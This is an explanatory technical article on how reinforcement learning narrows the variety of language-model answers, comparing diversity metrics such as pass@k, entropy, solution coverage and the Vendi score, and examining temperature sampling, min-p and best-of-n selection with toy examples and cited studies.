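# Variety in the answers of reinforcement-learned language models, compared with temperature sampling and best-of-n

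## What does it mean for a model to give varied answers, and how is variety measured?

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Because the picks are random, the same question can produce different answers. These may differ a great deal, or a hundred attempts at a maths problem may all give the same solution in slightly different words.

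Variety is useful to someone who wants several story ideas, and to a program that searches for a proof by making many attempts, since the program gains little if every attempt fails in the same way. One way to get variety is to raise the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often. Another, called best-of-n, is to draw many answers and keep the one that a checker or scoring model rates highest. A third is to train the model with an objective that rewards or preserves several good responses instead of only the best one. Interest in this third approach has grown because ordinary reinforcement learning makes models much more accurate on checkable problems but, according to a good deal of research, also narrows the range of their answers. The apparent size of that loss depends heavily on what counts as a different answer.

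### A model as a distribution over responses

Multiply together the probabilities of all the tokens in a response and the result is the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_T:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A model defines a probability distribution over all its possible replies to a prompt. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution a policy, as does *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training methods described below.

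Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A, B and C are correct and use different methods, and W is wrong. The model assigns a probability of 0.40 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.02 to C and 0.48 to W. A single draw is then correct with probability 0.52, and about three in four of the correct draws are A.

These probabilities come from several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush but soon changed subject to plant breeders' rights.

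Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on curated examples of questions with good answers. The model learns the question-and-answer format from these examples.

The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on those choices, without fitting a reward model.

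Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the model of human preferences used in RLHF with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, draws a group of responses to the same prompt, called rollouts, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Both RLHF and RLVR often penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the order in which the two are compared.

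In RLVR, the checker gives every correct response the same reward, so A, B and C in the toy example each earn 1. The model therefore gets no extra reward for continuing to produce C.

### When two answers count as different

A mode is a group of similar responses that together hold a notable share of the probability. Mode collapse, which many papers call diversity collapse, is the loss of valid alternatives when one samples a model repeatedly on a single prompt. Training causes collapse if it drives the probability of the valid answers B and C to zero, but not if it eliminates only W, which is invalid.

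Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so the interesting differences are in the reasoning path, the sequence of steps that leads to it. Two paths differ when they use different methods, not just different wording. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint (such as coordinate or classical geometry). Two annotators with engineering-related degrees judged each of 80 pairs of solutions. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, which is decent, but it shows that even qualified people sometimes disagree about whether two solutions use the same method.

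For some tasks, a program can measure variety exactly by identifying the solution mode of each response. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose checker returns whether a response is correct and which mode it belongs to. One of its five domains is Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work, and the modes are these different routes to the same result. In the graph-colouring domain, the modes are different valid answers. However, few of the questions people ask a model come with a program that can recognise every method.

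### pass@k and what it rewards

The most common statistic in this literature is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response is correct with probability p, and the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the toy example p is 0.52, which gives a pass@1 of 0.52 and a pass@8 of 0.997.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite sample. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the programming model Codex. Draw n responses, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then compute

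1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain no correct response. It may seem simpler to put c/n into the first formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average. With 200 samples, one of them correct, the proper estimate of pass@100 is 0.50 and the shortcut gives 0.39.

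Papers report pass@k as an average over many problems. Average pass@1 and average pass@256 can move in opposite directions, although they can't on any single problem, where a higher chance of success per attempt raises pass@k at every k. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that one Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. If further training raised the second probability to 0.60 and reduced the third to zero, average pass@1 would rise but average pass@256 would fall.

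| Problem | p before | p after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middling | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hard | 0.005 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Average pass@1 rises from 0.36 to 0.50 while average pass@256 falls from 0.91 to 0.67. The gain on the middling problem doesn't raise pass@256, because the old model already solved it at least once in 256 attempts. The loss on the hard problem barely lowers pass@1. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, also recorded rising pass@1 and falling pass@256 over the later part of RLVR training on Countdown.

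Pass@k measures whether at least one of k answers is correct, so a high value at large k does not show that a model uses many methods. The formula depends only on p and k. If all the probability of B and C moves to A, so that A has 0.52 and W keeps 0.48, pass@k stays the same at every k, even though two of the three methods have vanished. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), a paper on a more diverse form of reinforcement learning, nevertheless states that pass@k "emphasizes the model's ability to generate diverse correct solutions". A falling pass@256 shows that the model no longer solves some problems within 256 attempts, which is a different loss from forgetting a second method on a problem it still solves.

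Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, looked for this blind spot in trained models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,500 grade-school maths problems in two ways. One used GRPO, and the other drew eight responses to each problem and trained the model to imitate the shortest correct one. Over three runs of each, the number of different final answers per problem fell by 1.30 on average under GRPO and rose by 0.56 under imitation. Yet the two methods had nearly equal scores on pass@8 (0.914 for GRPO and 0.910 for imitation) and pass@32 (0.969 and 0.972). Only pass@1 differed clearly, at 0.634 for GRPO and 0.571 for imitation.

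The experimental evidence is weaker than the algebraic argument. Each problem has one right answer, so most of the gap in answer counts comes from GRPO making fewer errors, as Rath and colleagues found. Among correct solutions, GRPO's still had about 15% less variety in their three-word sequences, but this measures wording and doesn't show that GRPO lost any solution methods. With only 100 test problems, the comparison could also have missed differences of two or three percentage points in pass@8 or pass@32.

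### Counting responses

Entropy is a measure of spread. For responses with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one response has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Researchers compute it over next tokens or over final answers. Its exponential, called the effective number, is easier to interpret. An effective number of 3 means as much spread as three equally likely responses. The toy policy has an entropy of 1.03 and an effective number of 2.79. Entropy does not account for correctness, so it also rises when a model gives a wider variety of wrong answers.

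Solution coverage is the share of all distinct correct solutions that appear in a given number of samples. It can be measured when a program can list every correct solution. Zhou and Li do this for Countdown with an exact solver that treats reordered sums and products as the same expression. Coverage is the most direct measure of how many methods a model still uses, but it requires a complete list of solutions, which ordinary maths problems lack. It also depends on the number of samples. In the toy example, expected coverage is 0.57 after eight draws and 0.96 after a hundred, because C usually takes many draws to appear.

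Coverage also goes up when a model becomes more accurate, because more of its draws are correct. To remove that effect, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose pairwise correct-mode diversity, the chance that two correct responses belong to different modes. If q_c is the share of correct responses in mode c, this chance equals 1 − Σ q_c². The measure is undefined when a model gives no correct responses.

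The table below compares the toy policy with two collapsed versions of it. In both, the probability of B and C has moved to A. The second also splits the wrong response into three different ones, each with probability 0.16.

| Measure | Toy policy | Collapsed onto A | Collapsed, with three wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| pass@8 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.69 | 1.22 |
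| Effective number of responses | 2.79 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Expected coverage, 8 draws | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise correct-mode diversity | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column entropy reports more variety than at the start, although only one correct method is left.

Real models can also be accurate while giving answers that vary little. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven frontier models on the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench. The models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, with an average pairwise diversity of 0.232. Among the models with under two billion parameters, the most varied had a diversity of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% correctly. On one set of graph-colouring problems, every response from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct, but eight draws produced only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that systems with high final-answer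 accuracy recover substantially fewer distinct strategies than humans do, with particularly large gaps in geometry and number theory.

### Comparing texts

Most prompts have no list of solutions or program that recognises modes, so researchers compare the texts directly. Counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, takes the least computation. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. Self-BLEU, a related measure, scores how much each response overlaps with the others. These methods measure only wording, not meaning, and distinct-n also falls as responses get longer because longer texts repeat more n-grams.

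Embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate neural network turns each response into a vector, and the measure is the average distance between pairs of vectors. It can disagree sharply with n-gram counts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 from its base version to a version trained for reasoning. On story-writing prompts, a length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which suggests far more varied wording, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which suggests that the stories became much more alike in meaning.

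Embedding distance is not much more reliable than n-gram distance for measuring variety in reasoning paths. Lee and colleagues took solutions that share a method and reworded them lightly, for example turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. On both measures, these pairs were further apart than pairs of solutions with different methods. Correct solutions to one problem also share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer, which obscures differences in method. Across several measures, including two designed for mathematics, they found that scores could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

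Their alternative is to have a strong language model sort correct solutions by approach, then calculate the number of different approaches expected in N correct samples, which they call cov@N. The model matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, which is about how often the humans agreed with each other and probably as good as can be expected at present.

Another difficulty is knowing what counts as a high similarity score. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models converge on the same ideas. The original study had treated a similarity above 0.8 as convergence and used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, where the typical similarity is about 0.11. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses that answer the same prompt but express different ideas, between 20% and 32%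 of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from answering the same question. Some real convergence remained, since the original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

### The Vendi score

An average distance has a further weakness, which is that it flattens out. With two equally common and wholly dissimilar kinds of response, the average dissimilarity is 0.5. With four it is 0.75 and with eight 0.875, so each doubling of variety moves the number less. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, goes 2, 4, 8. To compute it, take n responses and fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Divide the table by n, find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n, and calculate

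Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues sum to one, like the shares of distinct types in a population, so the result can be interpreted as an effective number of different outputs.

The score is only as good as its similarity function. If that function treats the toy policy's four responses as entirely different, a large sample scores 2.79, the same as the exponential of the entropy. If it treats A and B as identical because they share notation, the score drops to 2.18 and no longer reflects their difference in method. The formula also determines how much rare responses count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises it to a family of scores with an adjustable order. For the toy policy, an order near zero gives almost 4, because C counts nearly as much as A, and an infinite order gives 2.08, because only the most common response counts.

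Effective numbers also depend on what is counted. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 models asked to write a metaphor about time, and used a language model to label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. When every comparison was counted, the effective number was 6.23. But some responses gave several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

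### One score, several trends

All of these measures reduce a pair of texts to one number. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 25 numbers, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style.

Annotators rated 90 pairs of responses for overall similarity, then rated meaning and form separately in a second round. Meaning had the largest effect on overall similarity, but form had a separate effect. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that applies the same embedding network sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of form was 0.140, too weak to distinguish from zero. Whether both responses used lists correlated much more strongly with form, at 0.590.

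They then sampled 18 models at least 30 times on each of 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they compared the distance between responses from different models with the distance between responses from the same model:

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra), where D_inter is the average distance between responses from different models, D_intra is the average distance between responses from the same model, and D_random is the average distance between responses drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 when responses from two models differ no more than responses from one model. With embedding distance, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91, so the models look nearly the same. But N is 0.34 with BLEU, which measures word overlap, and 0.12 when comparing how responses open.

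Different measures of variety can show opposite trends over time. For 15 open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between models shrank by 10.0%, while the sentence-level distance grew by 9.6%. Differences in form also changed unevenly. The distance between models fell by 39.8% for whether they use lists, but rose by 169% for how they close a response. A researcher who used only the embedding score would report that models are converging, and would miss the growing differences in what their sentences say and how their responses end.

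The results are less mixed for distances between answers from a single model, which are the distances relevant to repeated sampling. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 fell, so newer models give more similar answers by most of these measures. Qiu and colleagues could not hold size or architecture constant across releases, so the trend cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning or any other single cause.

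## What does raising the sampling temperature change?

The cheapest way to get more varied answers from a model is to leave its weights alone and change how a program samples from it. Temperature, written T, rescales the next-token probabilities. If the model gives a token the probability p, the program draws that token with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

after dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary, so that the new probabilities add up to one. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution as it is. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between tokens, and at zero the program always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures narrow the gaps, and an extremely high one makes every token in the vocabulary about equally likely.

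### Odds change, the ranking doesn't

In the toy policy, A is 20 times as likely as C (0.40 against 0.02). If each response is a single token, temperature raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so it becomes 400 at T = 0.5 and about 4.5 at T = 2. No temperature brings it below 1, so C never becomes more likely than A. The formula also doesn't depend on whether a response is correct.

In the toy policy, the most likely response, W, is wrong, so raising the temperature makes the policy more accurate. But real models usually have many wrong continuations that are each unlikely, so the right half of the table replaces W with 48 wrong responses, each with probability 0.01.

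| | One wrong response, T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | 48 wrong responses, T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.355 | 0.913 | 0.400 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.057 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| All wrong responses | 0.575 | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.027 | 0.480 | 0.815 |
| Expected coverage, 8 draws | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

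With 48 wrong responses, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the probability of C only from 0.020 to 0.024, while the total probability of the wrong responses rises from 0.480 to 0.815. Eight draws then include fewer of the three correct methods than at T = 1, even though the distribution is flatter.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast each token's probability changes with temperature. From this it follows that, starting at T = 1, a small rise in temperature increases a token's probability only if that probability is below one divided by the effective number of tokens. This threshold is 0.36 in the original toy policy and 0.056 in the version with 48 wrong responses. B has a probability of 0.10, so it becomes more likely in the original policy and less likely in the other version.

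### From one token to a whole response

A real response has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the program applies the temperature at each of them. This is different from applying the formula once to whole responses, which would give each response y the probability

π(y | x)^(1/T) / Z

with the same Z for all of them. Token-by-token sampling gives

π(y | x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

where each Zₜ is the sum over the vocabulary at that step. These sums depend on the tokens chosen so far, so responses that take different routes have different denominators.

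Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow X, and only one can follow Y, so each X response has probability 0.2 and the Y response has 0.4. At T = 0.25, sharpening the distribution over whole responses would raise the Y response to 0.84. Temperature sampling instead sharpens the distribution for each token, which lowers the Y response to 0.17 and raises each X response to 0.28, because X is the more likely first token. Temperature therefore preserves the ranking of next tokens but can reverse the ranking of complete responses. Power sampling, a different technique, aims to sharpen the distribution over whole responses.

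Small changes in the error rate per token also have large effects on long responses. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a solution, a 500-token solution has a 0.61 probability of avoiding such an error. If a higher temperature raises the chance per token to 1 in 100, that probability falls to 0.007.

### Cutting off the tail

A common remedy is to exclude the least likely tokens before each draw. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Min-p sampling, from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

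Top-p and min-p can behave very differently at high temperatures. In the toy policy with 48 wrong responses, at T = 2, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps 43 of the wrong responses, because together they have most of the probability. Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 deletes every response with a probability below 0.2 × 0.107, or 0.021. This removes all 48 wrong responses, which have 0.017 each, and keeps C, which has 0.024. A, B and C then have probabilities of 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13. This works only because every wrong response is less likely than C, and a fraction of 0.25 would have deleted C too. In the original toy policy, neither method can remove W, because it is the most likely response.

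### The best temperature depends on the number of attempts

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the chance of solving a question changes with temperature. They tested four open models: Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. The questions came from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), MATH-500 (maths problems) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs). For each model and question, they typically drew 1,500 responses at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2.

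The success curves have two shapes. When the greedy answer is correct, the curve starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. When the greedy answer is wrong, the curve starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. For some of these questions the peak comes at a temperature just above zero, so a little randomness is enough to move the model away from its wrong answer.

The evidence for a single peak is a little weaker than it looks, because the curve-fitting procedure forces every curve to have one. Orly and colleagues report that only a negligible fraction of questions departed from the pattern, mostly by amounts that could be noise. Dang and colleagues prove that, outside some edge cases, the probability of any one response has a single peak as temperature changes. But a question can have many correct responses that peak at different temperatures, so their total probability can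 have several peaks.

Harder questions tend to have a narrower range of useful temperatures. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed, at its best temperature, for a 63% chance of at least one success. They count a temperature as useful if it gives at least half the question's peak success rate. Each tenfold increase in hardness narrows the useful range by about the same amount, which for Qwen3-8B was 0.39 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on Hi-ToM. The trend was much weaker for Mistral on MATH-500, where the range narrowed by only 0.05 and hardness explained just 2% of the variation in width.

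If the best temperature differs between questions, spreading the attempts over several temperatures seems sensible. Orly and colleagues calculated the mix that maximises average pass@k for each number of attempts, k. This mix beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. However, a user who knows k can get most of that advantage from a single temperature chosen for that k. The table gives pass@k for Mistral on LiveCodeBench.

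| Attempts (k) | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Best single temperature | Optimal mix | Even spread over all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.186 (T = 0.3) | 0.186 | 0.166 |
| 16 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.466 | 0.475 (T = 0.8) | 0.475 | 0.419 |
| 128 | 0.553 | 0.725 | 0.739 | 0.744 (T = 0.9) | 0.744 | 0.678 |
| 512 | 0.660 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.891 (T = 1.0) | 0.891 | 0.833 |

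A temperature of 0.3 works best for one attempt but poorly for 512. Orly and colleagues compared mixes of temperatures with single temperatures for four models on LiveCodeBench, using up to 512 attempts. When they chose and scored both on the same questions, the optimal mix never beat the best single temperature by more than half a percentage point for any model. Spreading attempts evenly across temperatures needs no tuning but does noticeably worse.

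Part of the explanation is that splitting attempts between temperatures leaves fewer for the one that works best on each question. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and each has a 2% success rate at its own best temperature and 1.2% at a compromise between them. With 100 attempts at the compromise, the chance of solving each question is 70%. With 50 attempts at each of the two best temperatures, it is 64%, assuming the 50 at the other question's best temperature all fail. Under that assumption, when success rates are low, splitting helps only if the rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise. Hard questions often share useful temperatures, so this condition is often not met.

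Also, only some questions matter at a given k. With 500 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a question that needs two attempts at any reasonable temperature, and it will probably not solve one that needs 50,000. Extra attempts help most on questions that need about k attempts, so the best single temperature is roughly the one that suits those questions.

Orly and colleagues left out questions whose fitted success rate never reached one in a thousand, so the results don't cover the problems where a rare method might matter most. They also measured pass@k, which doesn't count how many different methods the answers use.

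A separate test on the harder Hi-ToM questions combined min-p with a temperature of 2. At that temperature, Qwen3-0.6B's pass@1 was 1.8% without min-p and 10.4% with the best min-p setting, compared with 8.9% for ordinary sampling at its best temperature. For Mistral, the best min-p setting reached a pass@16 of 53.2%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary sampling at its best temperature, but this advantage disappeared by 1,024 attempts. Removing unlikely tokens clearly makes high temperatures more usable here. However, each question lists 15 options, so a blind guess is right about 7% of the time. Some of the gain at larger k may therefore come from guessing more evenly among the options.

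### Can temperature undo a loss caused by training?

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that raising the temperature often fails to restore variety when training has made a model's answers too similar. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, from recall, the share of the reference distribution that the outputs cover. Recall is similar to solution coverage.

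Verine and colleagues start from the premise that few tokens are acceptable at most points in a text. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, they estimated that about 0.03% of the vocabulary held 90% of the probability. A model also gives some probability to all the other tokens, and a higher temperature increases it. They prove in a simplified mathematical model that, under mild conditions, recall eventually falls as temperature rises. In a small model they trained to write multiplication problems, recall first rose with temperature and then dropped to zero.

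The most direct test by Verine and colleagues used the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded working code. They sampled each model on CodeContests at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Reinforcement learning raised precision and lowered recall, and raising the temperature increased recall little or not at all before recall fell. The experiment can't show how much variety training removed, or whether temperature restored any of it, because the paper defines recall for code as pass@100 minus pass@1. If training raises pass@1 from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves pass@100 at 0.6, recall falls from 0.4 to 0.2 even though the model solves just as many problems in 100 attempts.

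Raising the temperature did help on MathQA-Python, a set of simpler coding problems. For Olmo-1B, a small open model with ordinary next-token training, going from T = 1 to T = 1.6 raised recall from 0.37 to 0.47 but lowered precision from 0.42 to 0.20.

Verine and colleagues propose training for recall first and adjusting the temperature afterwards. One of their objectives multiplies the loss on each token by q^(−0.4), where q is the model's current probability for that token. A token with probability 0.01 then gets about five times the weight of one with probability 0.5, which pushes the model to cover rare continuations. On MathQA-Python, this gave a recall of 0.50 at a precision of 0.21, only slightly better than the ordinary model at T = 1.6.

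The gain was clearer in story writing, where recall is the share of human-written stories that lie close to the model's stories in an embedding space. Another of their objectives raised Olmo-1B's recall from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no change in precision. On the same task, top-p sampling with p = 0.5 cut recall from 8.6% to 0.1% and raised precision from 85% to above 99%.

### Temperature during training

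During reinforcement learning, temperature has a different role: it determines which rollouts the model learns from. A temperature that is too low can make every rollout for a prompt take the same approach, so GRPO has no alternative to reinforce. If the temperature is too high, most rollouts are noise. The effect of the training temperature stays in the weights, whatever temperature a user later samples at.

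Most training runs fix the temperature in advance, but Dang and colleagues' method, TAMPO, adjusts it during training. At each step, the program draws a temperature from ten candidates between 0.6 and 1.5 and samples rollouts at that temperature. It then calculates how likely each rollout would have been at each of the ten temperatures. A candidate's score rises if it makes above-average rollouts likely and falls if it makes below-average ones likely. Later steps favour candidates with higher scores. TAMPO adds almost no computation because it reuses the existing rollouts.

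They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 200 steps and tested it on five maths benchmarks, always sampling at T = 1.

| Training temperature | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
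| TAMPO | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Pass@8 rises with the fixed training temperature, which fits the idea that more varied rollouts help, but the differences are small. TAMPO's lead over the best fixed temperature is also fragile. On pass@8, TAMPO solves one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and two more of the 40 in AMC 2023, and the differences on the other three benchmarks cancel out.

TAMPO also has its own settings, which affect its results. When it always chose the candidate with the most credit, instead of drawing among the leading ones, average pass@1 fell to 40.9%, lower than with any fixed temperature in the comparison.

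## What does best-of-n selection do to variety?

Unlike raising the temperature, best-of-n selection leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A program draws n responses to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the program gives the user the highest-rated response, choosing at random if several tie. The scorer can be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a checker that tests whether the answer is correct.

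Best-of-n selection can greatly change the mix of answers returned when someone repeats the procedure many times. It can't affect the variety of the n candidates in each run, because the program draws them all before it picks one.

Suppose a perfect checker scores answers from the earlier toy policy, and the user runs best-of-4 eight times, which takes 32 draws. On average, the 32 candidates include 81% of the three correct methods, while the eight returned answers include 69%. A user who wants several methods therefore does better to keep every correct candidate than to keep one from each batch.

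### The pool of candidates

Best-of-n can only select from the answers the model samples, so a narrow pool can limit it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that more varied candidates improve the result. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the pool. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B produced an average of 15.6 distinct openings, measured by the first 300 characters of each response, while the reinforcement-learned version produced 3.2. The numbers of distinct final answers were much closer, at 9.42 for the base version and 7.98 for the reinforcement-learned version.

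The narrower pool reduced accuracy only slightly in that experiment. With a perfect checker, best-of-n accuracy equals pass@n. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, pass@256 was 63.7% for the base model and 63.0% for the reinforcement-learned one. Many of the extra openings may have been different wordings of the same approach, or the start of wrong solutions.

The candidates don't have to be independent draws. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent sampling with asking for n responses in a single pass, and with generating them one at a time while showing the model its earlier responses. With matched budgets, both alternatives gave more varied candidates than independent sampling, at comparable quality. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) instead trains the model for the best of k samples. The formulas below assume independent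 draws.

### The distribution of returned answers

With a perfect checker and n = 4, best-of-n returns W only if all four draws are W, which has probability 0.48⁴, or about 0.05. Otherwise it returns a random one of the correct candidates, so A, B and C keep their original odds of 20:5:1 and their probabilities rise to 0.73, 0.18 and 0.04. Selection removes most of the errors without narrowing the range of correct methods, but it doesn't make C any more common relative to A.

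A reward model usually gives each response a different score, even when several are equally correct. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a response y when no two responses have the same score:

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The formula subtracts the chance that all n candidates score lower than y from the chance that none scores higher.

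Suppose a reward model ranks C first, then A, B and W. The table compares it with the perfect checker.

| | One draw | Perfect checker, n = 4 | Perfect checker, n = 64 | C ranked first, n = 4 | C ranked first, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.274 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.726 |
| W | 0.480 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
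| Pairwise correct-mode diversity | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence from one draw | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 2.50 |
| log n − (n − 1)/n | 0 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 0.64 | 3.17 |

Under this ranking, C becomes more likely than A at n = 64, which no temperature could make happen. Diversity among the correct answers falls at n = 4, recovers at n = 64 because A and C share the probability, and is almost zero by n = 1,000, when nearly every returned answer is C. The size of the score differences doesn't matter. If C scores 1.00 and A scores 0.99, best-of-n still returns C whenever both are among the candidates.

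### How far selection moves the model

The last row of the table is a well-known formula for the KL divergence between the returned answers and the original model. To derive it, assume that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Let F(r) be the probability that one draw scores at most r. All n candidates score at most r with probability F(r)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the winning score:

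n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹ f(r)

where f is the original density of scores. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the density of a response with score r by n F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4, the multiplier is 0.5 for a response of median score and 4 for one at the very top.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the returned answers. The average of log F(r) for the winner is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

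The result is the same for every language model and every continuous reward. For example, if a prompt has a million equally likely responses, all with different scores, best-of-64 reduces their effective number by a factor of e^3.17, or about 24, to roughly 42,000. Those 42,000 could include every method or only one, depending on which responses score highest.

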